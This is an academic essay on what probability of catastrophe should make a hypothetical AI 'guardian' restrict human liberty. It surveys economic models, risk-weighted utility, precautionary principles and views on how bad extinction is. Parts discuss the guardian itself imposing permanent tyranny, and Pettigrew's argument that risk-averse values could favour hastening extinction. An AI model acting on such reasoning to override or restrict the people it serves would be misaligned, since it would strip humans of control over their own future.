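Longer lives affect the cutoffs differently because, as Jones puts it, they are "in the same units" as extinction risk. An extra century of life does not lose its value the way an extra million dollars does. Halving mortality makes the discounted future about a third more valuable, which would justify a risk of about 25% without any economic gain. When Jones used a lower discount rate, which gives the future more weight, the cutoff for infinite consumption at a coefficient of 2 fell from 7.1% to 3.1% without longer lives, because extinction would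 destroy more. With longer lives, it rose from 30% to 91%, because many more future people would benefit from them. The prospect of longer lives is also central to Bostrom's 2026 paper on when to build superintelligence.

A simpler version of the model suggests that a guardian's threshold should fall as people get richer. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year but also has a fixed chance of killing everyone each year. Jones shows that people should keep it running only while the growth rate divided by the yearly risk exceeds the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. That value is now six, so the guardian should stop the AI if the yearly risk is above about 1.7%, whatever the coefficient of risk aversion. But life becomes more valuable as people get richer. Once consumption had doubled, the threshold would be 1.5% a year at a coefficient of 1, 0.8% at 2 and 0.4% at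 3.

With a yearly risk of 1%, people with a coefficient of 1 should therefore run the AI for 40 years, which would multiply their consumption by 55 and give them a one in three chance of dying out. People with a coefficient of 2 should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% total risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, people with a coefficient of 2 should never start. Jones points out that poor people have more reason to accept the risk than rich people. At a coefficient of 2, someone with half the average consumption would accept a yearly risk of up to 4%, more than twice the average person's limit, though both have the same formula for wellbeing.

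### Why another model gives a far lower threshold

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) asked a similar question and got a much wider range of answers. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI leads to human extinction or something comparable.) They compared a world that grows at 1.75% a year with one in which AI takes over the most important decisions and then either kills everyone immediately or serves people perfectly. With 30% growth after a successful takeover and a 3% discount rate, the highest acceptable risk is about 45% at a risk-aversion coefficient of 1, 0.28% at 1.5 and 0.001% at 2. At 0.7, any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable.

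Growiec and Prettner think coefficients from 0.7 to 2 comfortably cover the reasonable empirical estimates. If they are right about that and the rest of their model, a guardian that knew everything about the technology might still have to choose between forbidding it at a risk of one in 100,000 and allowing it at almost any risk.

At a coefficient of 2, Growiec and Prettner's cutoff is more than 4,000 times lower than Jones's, although they assumed much faster growth, which should make the gamble more attractive. The main reason is that the two models value life differently relative to consumption. Jones adjusted ū so that a year of life was always worth six years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner instead scored life at bare subsistence as zero, the same as death, and let the value of life follow from the formula. Their cutoffs imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence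 level. A year of life is then worth about 11 years of consumption at a coefficient of 1, 430 years at 1.5 and 47,000 years at 2. At a coefficient of 2, people's lives already score so close to the maximum that more wealth could hardly raise the score, while death would reduce it to zero.

These figures are hard to believe. If the average person consumes $40,000 a year, subsistence would cost 85 cents a year, and nobody behaves as though a year of life were worth 47,000 years of spending. If people today instead consumed 50 times the subsistence level, the same equations would give cutoffs of about 68%, 8.8% and 1.1%. The last is almost a thousand times the original, although the coefficient, growth rates and discount rate have not changed. The extremely low threshold therefore comes mostly from a judgment about how good ordinary life already is. Jones's choice has better support because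 it matches what people pay for their own safety, but those payments may not reflect how much they care about humanity's survival.

The discount rate also affects the threshold. At a coefficient of 1.5, Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. With a 3% discount rate, everything after that date counts for only about 0.28% of the total, which matches the immediate risk the planner would accept. Anyone who thinks people born in 200 years matter as much as people alive now would reject both figures.

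Growiec and Prettner warn that their method is "uncharted territory", because it assumes that the coefficient describing how people spread their spending over time also describes how much extinction risk humanity should accept. If researchers estimate this coefficient from people's choices among gambles, it may already include some risk aversion proper. If it does, a guardian that used it and also gave extra weight to the worst outcomes would count caution twice, and would be more cautious than the people it had learned from.

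### Giving extra weight to the worse outcomes

Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, illustrates risk aversion proper with a birdwatcher named Sheila. Every new species gives her the same pleasure as the last, so diminishing marginal utility does not apply. At one nature reserve she is certain to see 49 new species. At another she will see 100 if the migration has not started and none if it has, and she thinks each equally likely. The second reserve offers 50 species on average, but it seems sensible for her to choose the first. Under standard expected utility theory, which ranks options by their average utility, she should choose the second.

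The philosopher Lara Buchak developed risk-weighted expected utility theory to allow for choices like Sheila's. It starts with the score of the worst possible outcome, then adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well. For an option with three possible scores, from u₁ (the worst) to u₃ (the best), the value is

u₁ + r(chance of at least u₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(chance of u₃) × (u₃ − u₂)

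The function r describes a person's attitude to risk by turning probabilities into weights. It gives a probability of 0 a weight of 0 and a probability of 1 a weight of 1, and rises continuously in between. If r leaves every probability unchanged, the result is the ordinary average. If r squares the probabilities, a 50% chance of an improvement gets a weight of 25%. The second reserve is then worth 25 species to Sheila, and she should choose the first.

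Buchak's rationale, according to Easwaran's *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (2026), is that someone who reasons sensibly about means and ends must count an improvement in any possible outcome in an option's favour. They need not weight the improvement in exact proportion to the outcome's probability. Maximin, which judges an option only by its worst possible outcome, breaks the requirement to count every improvement because it ignores improvements to any other outcome.

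In the standard case, a free century has a worst score of 0 and an improvement of 1 with probability 1 − p. If r squares probabilities, the free century is worth (1 − p)², and the restricted one is still worth 0.95 because it involves no risk. The two are equal when p is about 2.5%, half the original threshold. Raising probabilities to other powers gives these results:

| Power | Sure number of species worth a 50% chance of 100 | Threshold in the standard case |
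|---|---|---|
| 1 (neutral) | 50 | 5% |
| 1.5 | 35 | 3.4% |
| 2 | 25 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 12.5 | 1.7% |

Risk aversion proper therefore has a modest effect in the standard case. Even a person who would choose 13 species for certain over an even chance of 100 would lower the threshold to about a third of its original value. By comparison, changing the coefficient from 1 to 3 in Jones's model with 10% growth lowered the threshold to about an eighteenth.

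### When extinction is not the worst outcome

Caution favours restriction only to the extent that restriction is the safe option. Suppose the guardian's powers bring a 1% chance of a permanent tyranny as bad as extinction. A risk-neutral person's threshold then rises from 5% to about 6%, and a cautious person who squares probabilities sees theirs rise from 2.5% to about 3.5%. If the tyranny would be ten times as bad as extinction, the thresholds are about 15% and 13%. The cautious person is then almost as reluctant to restrict people as the risk-neutral one, because caution makes them give more weight to both disasters.

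Pettigrew takes this reasoning much further. He argues that a person who is even mildly averse to risk, and who judges the future by its total balance of pleasure over pain, may have reason to prefer human extinction. He imagines four futures and scores them in years of extremely happy human life:

- In a long happy future, humanity survives for a billion years and almost everyone flourishes. It scores 10¹⁹ and has a probability of one in a million.
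- A mediocre long future, or a happy one of medium length, scores 10¹³. It is by far the most likely.
- If humanity goes extinct within a century, the future scores 10⁶. The probability is one in a thousand.
- In a long miserable future, most people live in unremitting pain for a billion years, perhaps as slaves of a small elite. It scores −10¹⁹ and has a probability of one in a billion.

A donor can give money to a Happy Future Fund that reduces the risk of extinction, or to a Quiet End Foundation that works for a painless end to humanity, or do nothing. The fund makes a happy future more likely, but by keeping humanity alive it also makes a miserable one slightly more likely. Under expected utility theory, the Happy Future Fund is the best choice, because the fund adds three times as much probability to the happy future as to the miserable one. For a donor who raises probabilities to the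 power of 1.5, the order is reversed, with the Quiet End Foundation first and the Happy Future Fund last.

The reversal happens because the best outcome is very unlikely. Raising one in a million to the power of 1.5 gives one in a billion, so the happy future loses 99.9% of its weight. The miserable future's weight rises to 1.5 in a billion, more than the happy future's, even though the miserable future is a thousand times less likely. In a revised version, *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew, 2022) uses a 1% chance of extinction and makes the happy future only a hundred times as likely as the miserable one. Pettigrew does not endorse hastening extinction and remains agnostic about what to conclude. Many readers will take the argument to refute one of its premises.

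If the argument works, a guardian whose mandate mentions only extinction would be protecting humanity from something that, by these values, is far from the worst outcome. A guardian that accepted these values itself, and could do nothing about miserable futures, would have no reason to prevent extinction, however likely it was.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reply that people who fear a miserable future should try to prevent it directly, for example by working against permanent totalitarianism. Whatever one's attitude to risk, replacing a possible miserable future with a mediocre or happy one is better than replacing it with extinction. This suggests that a guardian's mandate should cover permanent tyranny as well as extinction.

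Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also doubt that anyone could hasten extinction without making misery more likely. A voluntary end would need everyone's cooperation, as the founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement admits, and people want children. The realistic alternatives, such as wars, engineered diseases and reckless work on AI, could easily leave survivors in a worse world. These are good reasons not to act on Pettigrew's conclusion, but they do not show that a quiet end would be worse than survival if someone could choose it. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh acknowledge that they have left this open.

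A more fundamental reply is that Pettigrew scored the futures wrongly. A happy future would contain art, science and friendship, which might be good beyond the pleasure they bring, while a miserable future need not contain anything equally bad beyond its pain. Pettigrew accepts that a big enough difference would reverse his result. With his original numbers, the happy future would have to be more than 300 times as good as the miserable one is bad before the mildly cautious donor preferred the Happy Future Fund to doing nothing. He considers such adjustments somewhat ad hoc. He also rejects the suggestion that humanity's survival is valuable whatever happens to it, because people want humanity to continue in a good way. The scores could also be wrong in the other direction. If the worst pain is much worse than the greatest pleasure is good, even expected utility theory might favour extinction.

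### Is attitude to risk a matter of reason or of taste?

One could also reject Buchak's theory and hold that being rational requires being neutral about risk. Sheila would then be making a mistake, and so would a guardian that squares probabilities. The threshold would depend only on the scores and on how much of the risk a restriction removes.

One argument for neutrality is that caution can guarantee a loss. Suppose Sheila has a similar choice the next day, between seeing 49 different species for sure and a gamble in which she sees 100 if the migration has started and none if it has not. If she plays safe both times, she sees 98 species. If she gambles both times, she sees 100, because one of the gambles must succeed. Pettigrew replies that if Sheila knows about both choices in advance, under Buchak's theory she should consider them together and choose the two gambles. If she does not know,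 her loss does not prove she is irrational, because people who follow expected utility theory and change their minds in response to new evidence can also end up with combinations of bets that are certain to lose.

If a guardian faces thousands of independent local threats, good and bad luck will largely cancel out. A guardian that considered these threats together would therefore act almost as if it were neutral about risk, even if it squared probabilities. Extinction can happen only once, so its risk doesn't average out in this way. A cautious guardian might therefore use a risk-neutral threshold for local attacks and a lower one for threats to all of humanity.

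Kowalczyk and Venkatesh describe a stranger consequence of Buchak's theory. Suppose there is a 70% chance that civilisations everywhere become utopias, worth 100 each, and a 30% chance that they all become dystopias, worth −100 each. A person who squares probabilities thinks a planet is better off empty than exposed to this gamble. Humanity could end itself now, leaving a neighbouring planet exposed. It could also wait, with a 50% chance of developing the technology to prevent civilisation there too, and then end itself. Buchak's formula scores ending humanity now at −2 and waiting at −15.5, even though waiting might prevent a second unacceptable gamble. Waiting scores lower because the chance of emptying both planets takes more weight away from the best outcome than from the worst. A guardian with this attitude could have reason to refuse a useful new ability even if acquiring it required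 no sacrifice.

The case against requiring neutrality rests mainly on choices that seem reasonable. Suppose people can have a small prize for certain, or a gamble with a 98% chance of the small prize, a 1% chance of a prize ten times as big and a 1% chance of nothing. Many would take the sure prize. But if they could instead have a 2% chance of the small prize or a 1% chance of the big one, many of the same people would try for the big one. Expected utility theory forbids this combination, because both choices are about whether to give up a 2% chance of the small prize for a 1% chance of the big one. Someone who squares probabilities can make both choices consistently, because only in the first would gambling mean giving up a guaranteed prize.

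The two theories may not even disagree about such preferences. Pettigrew (2020) defends the standard theory in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory* by arguing that it can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory allows. If so, the scores Sheila gives to outcomes can reflect her caution, without a separate function. The guardian would still need to know how cautious she was, whichever theory it used.

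On Buchak's view, as Kowalczyk and Venkatesh describe it, a risk attitude is a person's judgment about how to pursue their goals under uncertainty, such as whether to concentrate on securing a good worst case. Ahmed explains in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality* that Buchak considers maximising expected utility sufficient but not necessary for rational preferences. People can give reasons for their risk attitudes and criticise extreme ones, even if reasoning does not lead to a single answer.

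Buchak thinks fewer attitudes to risk are acceptable when a choice affects other people. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, reports her argument that morality requires a high degree of caution by default, especially in decisions that mainly affect future generations. She says that if most people prefer chocolate ice cream, that is a good reason to buy chocolate for an acquaintance whose tastes are unknown. But if a sizeable minority would refuse a gamble, she thinks the fact that most people would take it is not a good enough reason to take it on the acquaintance's behalf. Pettigrew thinks this goes too far when the evidence strongly suggests that the person would accept the risk, although he agrees that cautious attitudes deserve extra weight when someone could be harmed.

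Kowalczyk and Venkatesh see no principled reason for the asymmetry. A person can complain that a decision-maker was too cautious as well as too reckless. In the standard case, at a 3% risk of catastrophe, someone who squares probabilities would object if the guardian left people free, while someone who is neutral about risk would object if it restricted them.

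## Do precautionary principles avoid the choice of a number?

Precautionary principles, which appear in many environmental agreements, are rules for preventing serious harm before anyone has proved that it will happen. A guardian that followed one would start restricting people at some level of danger, and that level would depend on how people worded or interpreted the principle. Most versions mention no probabilities, scores or attitudes to risk, which might make them appealing to the people who write a guardian's mandate.

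### What the principles have in common

Most versions of the precautionary principle combine uncertainty, harm and a precautionary response, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. The economist Alan Randall stated this structure generally: if the evidence for a threat is stronger than E, and the threat is more serious than T, we should use a remedy more potent than R. A guardian's mandate might fill in E, T and R by requiring that, if a published study shows how an experiment could create a disease that kills 15% of humanity, the guardian close every laboratory that does such experiments.

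The evidence condition in this rule contains no number, but it still sets a restriction threshold. The guardian would act on every danger with a published mechanism, including the extremely unlikely ones. The philosopher David Resnik, who defends a version of the principle that covers "plausible" threats, accepts that a threat can be plausible even if we think it almost impossible. A guardian that used his test might close laboratories over a risk of one in a billion.

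Other versions place the threshold in the choice of response. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Judging whether closing a laboratory is cost-effective requires comparing the cost of closure with how much harm it is likely to prevent. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* treats precaution as a "continuous variable" and stresses the implicit trade-offs in prioritizing some risks over others.

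### Who has to prove what

The best-known strong version comes from a 1998 conference at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, where about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met to define the principle. They agreed that when an activity threatens human health or the environment, people should take precautions "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". They also placed the burden of proof on those who want to carry out the activity.

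Under the Wingspread statement, the guardian in the standard case shouldn't wait for certainty, but the statement doesn't specify whether a 0.1% risk justifies restricting everyone for a century. If any possible harm counts as a threat, the threshold is practically zero. Putting the burden of proof on researchers doesn't set a threshold either. Nobody can prove that research is absolutely safe, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a misconception that the principle requires this. Researchers would have to show that their work is safe to some standard, which somebody must choose. Building a guardian also raises threats of harm, so its developers would have to meet the same standard.

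The transhumanist philosopher Max More proposed the proactionary principle as an opposing view. It starts from the value of people's freedom to innovate and puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict it. They must take into account the harms of the restriction, including lost opportunities, and favour measures that are proportionate to the danger and have a high expected value.

Suppose a mandate sets the threshold at 5%, and the evidence shows only that the risk from private laboratories is between 1% and 10%. Under the Wingspread statement, the guardian should close the laboratories because their owners cannot show that the risk is below 5%, while under the proactionary principle it should leave them open because nobody can show that the risk is above 5%. The burden of proof matters here only because the range includes the threshold. If the evidence put the risk between 6% and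 10%, both principles would lead to closure. The proactionary principle also needs a threshold, and More's appeal to expected value requires the break-even formula, which depends on a judgment about what a restricted century is worth.

### Avoiding the worst outcome

Some philosophers make precaution precise with maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If one option could yield 7 or 6 and another 15 or 5, maximin favours the first, even if the second has only a 1% chance of yielding 5.

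In the standard case, the worst outcome of leaving people free is catastrophe, which scores 0. A restriction that removes all the risk guarantees a score of 0.95. Maximin therefore requires the guardian to restrict people at any probability of catastrophe above zero, even one in a trillion. It would require the same if restricted life scored only 0.1.

Real restrictions would leave some risk. If catastrophe is possible whether or not the guardian acts, the worst outcomes are equally bad, so maximin no longer gives a reason to restrict people, even if doing so would cut the risk from 50% to 5%. A common way to break such ties is to compare the next-worst outcomes. That favours freedom here, because avoiding catastrophe with full liberty (valued at 1) is better than avoiding it under restrictions (0.95).

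The answer changes again if the guardian itself could cause a permanent tyranny. If tyranny is slightly better than extinction, maximin still requires restriction at any risk of extinction above zero. If tyranny is slightly worse, maximin forbids the restriction even when extinction is almost certain, and people should not build the guardian at all. The table compares these answers with the break-even probabilities, assuming a 1% chance of tyranny in the last two rows:

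| What the restriction could lead to | Maximin | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | Restrict at any risk above zero | 5% |
| 10% of the original extinction risk | Leave people free | 5.5% |
| No extinction, but perhaps a tyranny scored at 0.01 | Restrict at any risk above zero | About 6% |
| No extinction, but perhaps a tyranny scored at −0.01 | Never restrict | About 6% |

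Maximin requires ranking extinction and tyranny instead of choosing a number, and a tiny change in how bad tyranny seems can reverse the guardian's behaviour. If tyranny is worse than extinction, and a human dictator could impose it in a world without a guardian, the worst outcomes with and without a guardian would again be equally bad.

Minimax regret is another rule that needs no probabilities. It picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. In the standard case, the largest regret from restricting people is the 0.05 lost in a false alarm, while the largest from leaving them free is the 0.95 lost in a catastrophe. Under this rule, the guardian should therefore restrict them, and it should do so whenever restricted life is worth more than 0.5. Assuming a 50% chance of catastrophe would lead to exactly the same decisions, so in this case the rule has a very high probability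 built into it.

### Gardiner's conditions for using maximin

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A core precautionary principle* (2006), defends maximin only for a limited set of cases. He adapts his conditions from John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice:

- Nobody has reliable information about the probabilities.
- The people deciding care little for what they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
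- The other options have unacceptable possible outcomes.
- The threats are realistic.

Gardiner imagines two options. One leads to either $100 or being shot, and the other leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. When the odds are unknown, it seems foolish to risk being shot for an extra $50.

If the guardian knows that the risk of catastrophe is 3%, the first condition fails and Gardiner's principle does not apply. If it has no idea of the risk, the answer depends on whether people care little about the extra 0.05 that freedom would bring. Some would say they do, but someone who values restricted life at 0.8 would be giving up four times as much and might not consider that little. Deciding how much counts as "little" means making the same judgment that sets the break-even probability. The last condition also requires somebody to decide which threats are realistic.

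In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. When a precaution is sure to prevent catastrophe and requires almost no sacrifice, many rival rules recommend it, so the case doesn't show which rule to follow when precautions require large sacrifices. A guardian would need guidance mainly in those cases. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) also disputes that Gardiner's rule captures people's intuitions about precaution. It argues that a handful of practices from navigation do so better, and that nobody can rank these practices as stronger or weaker. If that is right, the people writing a mandate could not simply ask for a moderate amount of precaution.

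### Matching the precaution to the threat

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a critic of strong precautionary principles, defends a narrower one in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006). He thinks it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible, because people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, politicians delay when the burdens come now and the benefits much later, and sometimes nobody can assign probabilities.

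When the guardian knows the probability, Sunstein's first reason supports doing the ordinary calculation properly. In the standard case, the threshold is 5%, or 0.5% if people realise they had left out later generations and rescore catastrophe at −9. His second reason may not apply to an AI that never faces an election.

Sunstein discusses unknown probabilities in a later essay, *‘We simply do not know’*, with AI among his examples. He thinks regulators are rarely completely ignorant of the probabilities and can usually at least give a range. Under the standard case's values, a guardian that knew the risk was between 6% and 20% could restrict people without knowing more. If the risk was between 1% and 4%, it could leave them free. The difficulty arises when the range includes 5%. Sunstein would then ask how much worse the worst case is than the other possible outcomes, and how much we would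 lose by avoiding it. Maximin is most attractive when the worst case is far worse than the others and we would lose little by avoiding it.

Sunstein warns against using maximin for every threat of unknown probability. A society that paid to eliminate 1,000 possible catastrophes might have nothing left to spend on other dangers, including some with a 90% chance of happening. A guardian could use up people's liberty in the same way. If each restriction took away 5% of whatever value remained, a century with 20 restrictions would have only 36% of the value of a free one. Sunstein accepts that no simple rule can settle the hardest cases. He prefers strong protection when catastrophe is a genuine possibility and waiting would be imprudent, even if we end up taking too many precautions. Someone who values liberty more highly could agree with the rest of his analysis but prefer to risk taking too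 few.

Steel tries to make the precaution proportionate to the threat. In his view, uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction, and people should adjust the kind of harm, the required evidence and the response to fit each case. The principle must not also recommend against the precaution it supports, a requirement Steel calls consistency. Among the precautions that meet this requirement, people should prefer the cheaper ones. To apply the principle, they first choose a safety target, then find the weakest evidence requirement that keeps the principle consistent.

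Suppose the goal is a century without extinction or permanent tyranny, and the guardian's restriction has a 1% chance of causing tyranny. If we express the evidence requirement as a probability, a threshold of 1% or lower would count against the restriction as well as the danger it is meant to prevent. The threshold should therefore be just above 1%. The number would come from an estimate of the danger the guardian itself poses, so a safer guardian would have a lower threshold, which seems sensible.

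But the result depends on what the target includes. If the target left out tyranny, the restriction would no longer threaten it, so the threshold would fall almost to zero. If the target also required that everyone keep their basic liberties, a general restriction would be certain to violate it, and no level of risk could justify one. The 0.05 that people lose under restriction affects only the choice between precautions, unless the target counts that loss as a harm. Somebody therefore has to decide what we most need to protect before Steel's method can produce a threshold.

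### Does precaution forbid everything?

Sunstein's *Paralyzing Principle* compares precaution to insurance and agrees that spending a lot to prevent a small chance of catastrophe can be worthwhile, as when governments guard against terrorism. It objects to principles that apply to every risk, because every option carries risks. Leaving laboratories open might release a disease, but closing them might delay a vaccine, and the surveillance needed to keep them closed might help a future tyrant. A guardian that had to avoid every possible risk could neither close the laboratories nor leave them open.

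Randall replies that Sunstein is attacking an unusual version of the principle. Most versions cover only severe harms, and the harms of regulating and of not regulating are rarely equal. Steel supports this with historical evidence that delays in responding to early warnings have often led to lasting damage. When he examined supposed examples of excessive precaution, he found that governments had often not regulated at all, or had used mild and easily reversible measures, such as a warning label on American products containing saccharin. This is good evidence that ordinary regulators tend to act too late, but we can infer much less from it about a guardian whose precautions might include watching the whole world and whose mistakes might be irreversible.

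The philosopher Per Sandin suggests that precaution always concerns a particular danger. A doctor who gives antibiotics before surgery is taking a precaution against infection, even though heavy antibiotic use can breed resistant bacteria. Steel answers that nothing justifies ignoring plausible and serious side effects. A guardian that considered only the danger it was trying to prevent would overlook the dangers of its own power.

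Sunstein also objects that weak versions, such as the Rio Declaration's, are trivial, because no sensible person demands complete certainty before taking precautions. Steel replies that weak versions still exclude rules that can't be applied when the probability of harm is unknown. On this view, a mandate that said only "restrict people if the risk is above 5%" would be defective, because the guardian would do nothing about a threat whose probability it could not estimate. The mandate would also need a default for such threats, and choosing the default is another value judgment.

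Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that every serious version of the precautionary principle conflicts with reasonable conditions of rational choice. For example, a version might require choosing whichever option has the lower probability of catastrophe. If the risk is one in a billion over a free century and one in 1.1 billion over a century of total confinement, the guardian would have to confine everyone to reduce the risk by less than one in ten billion. One of Peterson's conditions implies, roughly, that a lower risk of disaster can be traded for other benefits at some rate. Anyone who accepts such a rate also accepts a break-even probability.

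Randall replies that Peterson assumes people can list every possible outcome, rank them all and judge which are more likely, while precautionary principles are meant for situations where this is impossible. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) similarly notes that people generally apply the principle when they cannot assign probabilities. This reply defends the principle as a rule for poorly informed regulators, but a guardian that was much better at estimating risks would need it less often. A defender could also reject Peterson's condition and hold that no other benefit can compensate for a higher risk of extinction, which is consistent but sets the guardian's threshold at zero.

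In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) offers an alternative based on her theory of risk-weighted utility, under which the costs of a precaution still count. She thinks this would justify very costly limits on human activity even if the risk of climate disaster is fairly small. Her approach avoids the paralysis that Sunstein describes, but policymakers have to decide how much extra weight to give worse outcomes.

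### The one percent doctrine

*Worst Case Scenario Thinking in a Dangerous World* describes a CIA briefing in November 2001 at which US Vice President Dick Cheney heard that Pakistani nuclear scientists might have met Osama bin Laden. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Cheney concluded that if there was a 1% chance that such scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the United States had to respond as if they certainly were. Suskind called this the one percent doctrine.

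The doctrine's number is explicit, but responding to a 1% risk as if catastrophe were certain is more extreme than having a 1% threshold. Someone certain of catastrophe should accept almost any restriction that prevents it, even one that reduces the value of life to 0.1 on the standard case's scale. That restriction breaks even only when the risk is 90%, but a guardian following the doctrine would impose it at 1%. At 0.9%, the doctrine would not require even a mild restriction.

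Critics often connect the doctrine with the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The US government argued that Saddam Hussein might give weapons of mass destruction to terrorists, but investigators found no stockpiles. Steel uses preemptive war in Iraq to illustrate his consistency test. Under this test, precaution could not justify the invasion if every version of the precautionary principle that supported it would also have recommended against it. There was surely more than a 1% chance that the war itself would be a disaster, so anyone who applied Cheney's reasoning to both dangers would have had to treat both as certain.

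### Precaution about advanced AI

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have an international legal obligation to reduce the risk that AI will cause human extinction. They base it on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law. They acknowledge that scientists disagree about the size of the risk, but say it is generally agreed to be above zero. This may be enough to show that governments must do something, but it does not establish how much. Someone who puts the risk at 0.01% and someone who puts it at 25% could both accept the obligation, even if the first wants safety audits and the second wants a worldwide ban.

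Other writers apply precaution to the treatment of AI systems, which might be conscious or have interests of their own. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) calls for institutional safeguards for certain autonomous systems because we cannot rule out that they matter morally. One of its conditions is that inaction must be riskier than proportionate preventive measures, a comparison that depends on both probabilities and values. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) says more explicitly that anyone who uses the principle must set a probability of sentience at which precautions begin, and that they cannot apply it confidently if they don't know which side of the threshold an AI is on. It also limits the principle to measures that impose relatively small burdens, which would exclude most of what a guardian might do.

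These two uses of precaution can conflict. If a guardian found a rival superintelligence that might destroy humanity and might also be conscious, precaution against extinction would favour deleting it, while precaution about its interests would favour leaving it alone. The guardian could not rule out either harm, so it would have to compare how likely and how bad each would be.

A mandate could prevent remote possibilities from triggering restrictions by requiring the guardian to ignore every probability below some cut-off, such as one in a million. Without a cut-off, some principles might rule out every option a guardian has. Peterson once formulated a version that removes any option with a non-zero probability of a sufficiently terrible outcome. But a cut-off, like a threshold, can allow a large total risk if the guardian applies it to each danger separately. Steel adds that a cut-off does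 not remove contradictions, because the probability of a precaution's own dangers may exceed it too. The facts also give no reason to choose one in a million over any other figure. People who accept the standard case's values would lose nothing if the guardian applied this cut-off to the total risk, since they would not restrict anyone below 5% anyway. For someone who thinks extinction is ten million times as bad as a needless century of restriction, the break-even probability is about one in ten million, so the cut-off would make the guardian ignore risks that they think it should prevent.

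## How bad would extinction be?

Whether it is reasonable to think extinction ten million times as bad as a century of needless restriction depends on what extinction would take away. Mogensen notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that many people think extinction would be a catastrophic tragedy but agree less about why.

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of the world's population with a war that kills everyone. David Thorstad, also a philosopher, retells the comparison in *High risk, low reward*. After the first war, billions would be dead, nations would fall and recovery would take centuries. In a blog post with the same title, Thorstad adds that the survivors would probably rebuild civilisation. With today's population, the second war would kill only about 80 million more people than the first, but Parfit thought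 it would be many times worse.

### What would be lost

On the total view, the second war is much worse because it also prevents the existence of everyone who would have lived later. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2020) cites Bostrom's 2013 estimate that humanity could support at least 10³² century-long lives if it settled the stars. On a person-affecting view, people who never exist lose nothing, so the second war is worse mainly because it kills the last 1%.

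On the total view, it doesn't matter how a large sum of happiness comes about. A dystopia with enough people in it may contain more happiness, on balance, than a smaller utopia, in which case losing the dystopia would be worse. Owen Clifton objects in *Does the value of rational activity explain the badness of human extinction?* that losing a utopian future seems terrible, while losing a dystopian one does not. He also cites the common intuition that we have reason to make people happy but no reason to create more people because they would be happy.

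Someone who shares that intuition can still think extinction is worse than the deaths it involves. In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) considers the idea that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, somewhat as a natural wonder is. If so, the right response is to sustain humanity, which does not require creating as many happy people as possible. On this view, the threshold need not keep falling as the possible future population grows. If humanity's survival were worth as much as 19 good centuries, on top of the century at stake in the standard case, the break-even probability would be 0.25%. But the view doesn't specify whether survival is worth 2, 19 or 2,000 centuries.

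Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them. She accepts only the last two because, as a contractualist, she thinks wrongness depends on what people could reasonably object to. Suppose the guardian faced one disease that kills everyone and another that painlessly makes everyone infertile. On her view, the second would be much less wrong to release, though the distress of living in the last generation would still count against it. On the total view, the two diseases would be almost equally bad if humanity had a long future ahead of it.

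In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) calls positions like Finneron-Burns's "equivalence views" because they hold that extinction is only as bad as the way it happens. "Further-loss views" also count what the world would lose afterwards, and pro-extinctionist views hold that extinction could be an improvement. In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) challenge both Frick and Finneron-Burns for assuming that merely possible people have no claim to be brought into existence. If such people do have claims, even a contractualist guardian would have to consider them.

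We can also count future people without giving much weight to how many there are. Average utilitarianism judges an outcome by how well off people are on average. In Tarsney and Thomas's example, ten billion people each have a wellbeing of 1, and we can either double everyone's wellbeing or create extra people with a wellbeing of 1.5. Creating extra people is better on the total view if there are enough of them, but doubling is better on the average view however many there are. Tarsney and Thomas show that the two views converge when our choice leaves a large enough population unaffected, including past humans and animals. When that population is huge, each additional happy life raises the average by about the same small amount, so numbers matter again. They think the real unaffected population is large enough to make extinction substantially more important on the average view.

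### Adding later generations to the standard case

The standard case so far covers a single century. Suppose now that the restriction still lasts one century and removes all the risk, but that survival brings 1,000 further centuries, each worth 1. Leaving people free is worth 1,001 × (1 − p) on average, and restricting them is worth 1,000.95. The two are equal when

p = 0.05 / 1,001 ≈ 0.005%

or about one in 20,000. The threshold has fallen by a factor of a thousand although people's view of liberty hasn't changed. Feeble restrictions become much easier to justify too. A measure that removes only 2% of the risk broke even at 72% when one century counted, and now it breaks even at 0.25%.

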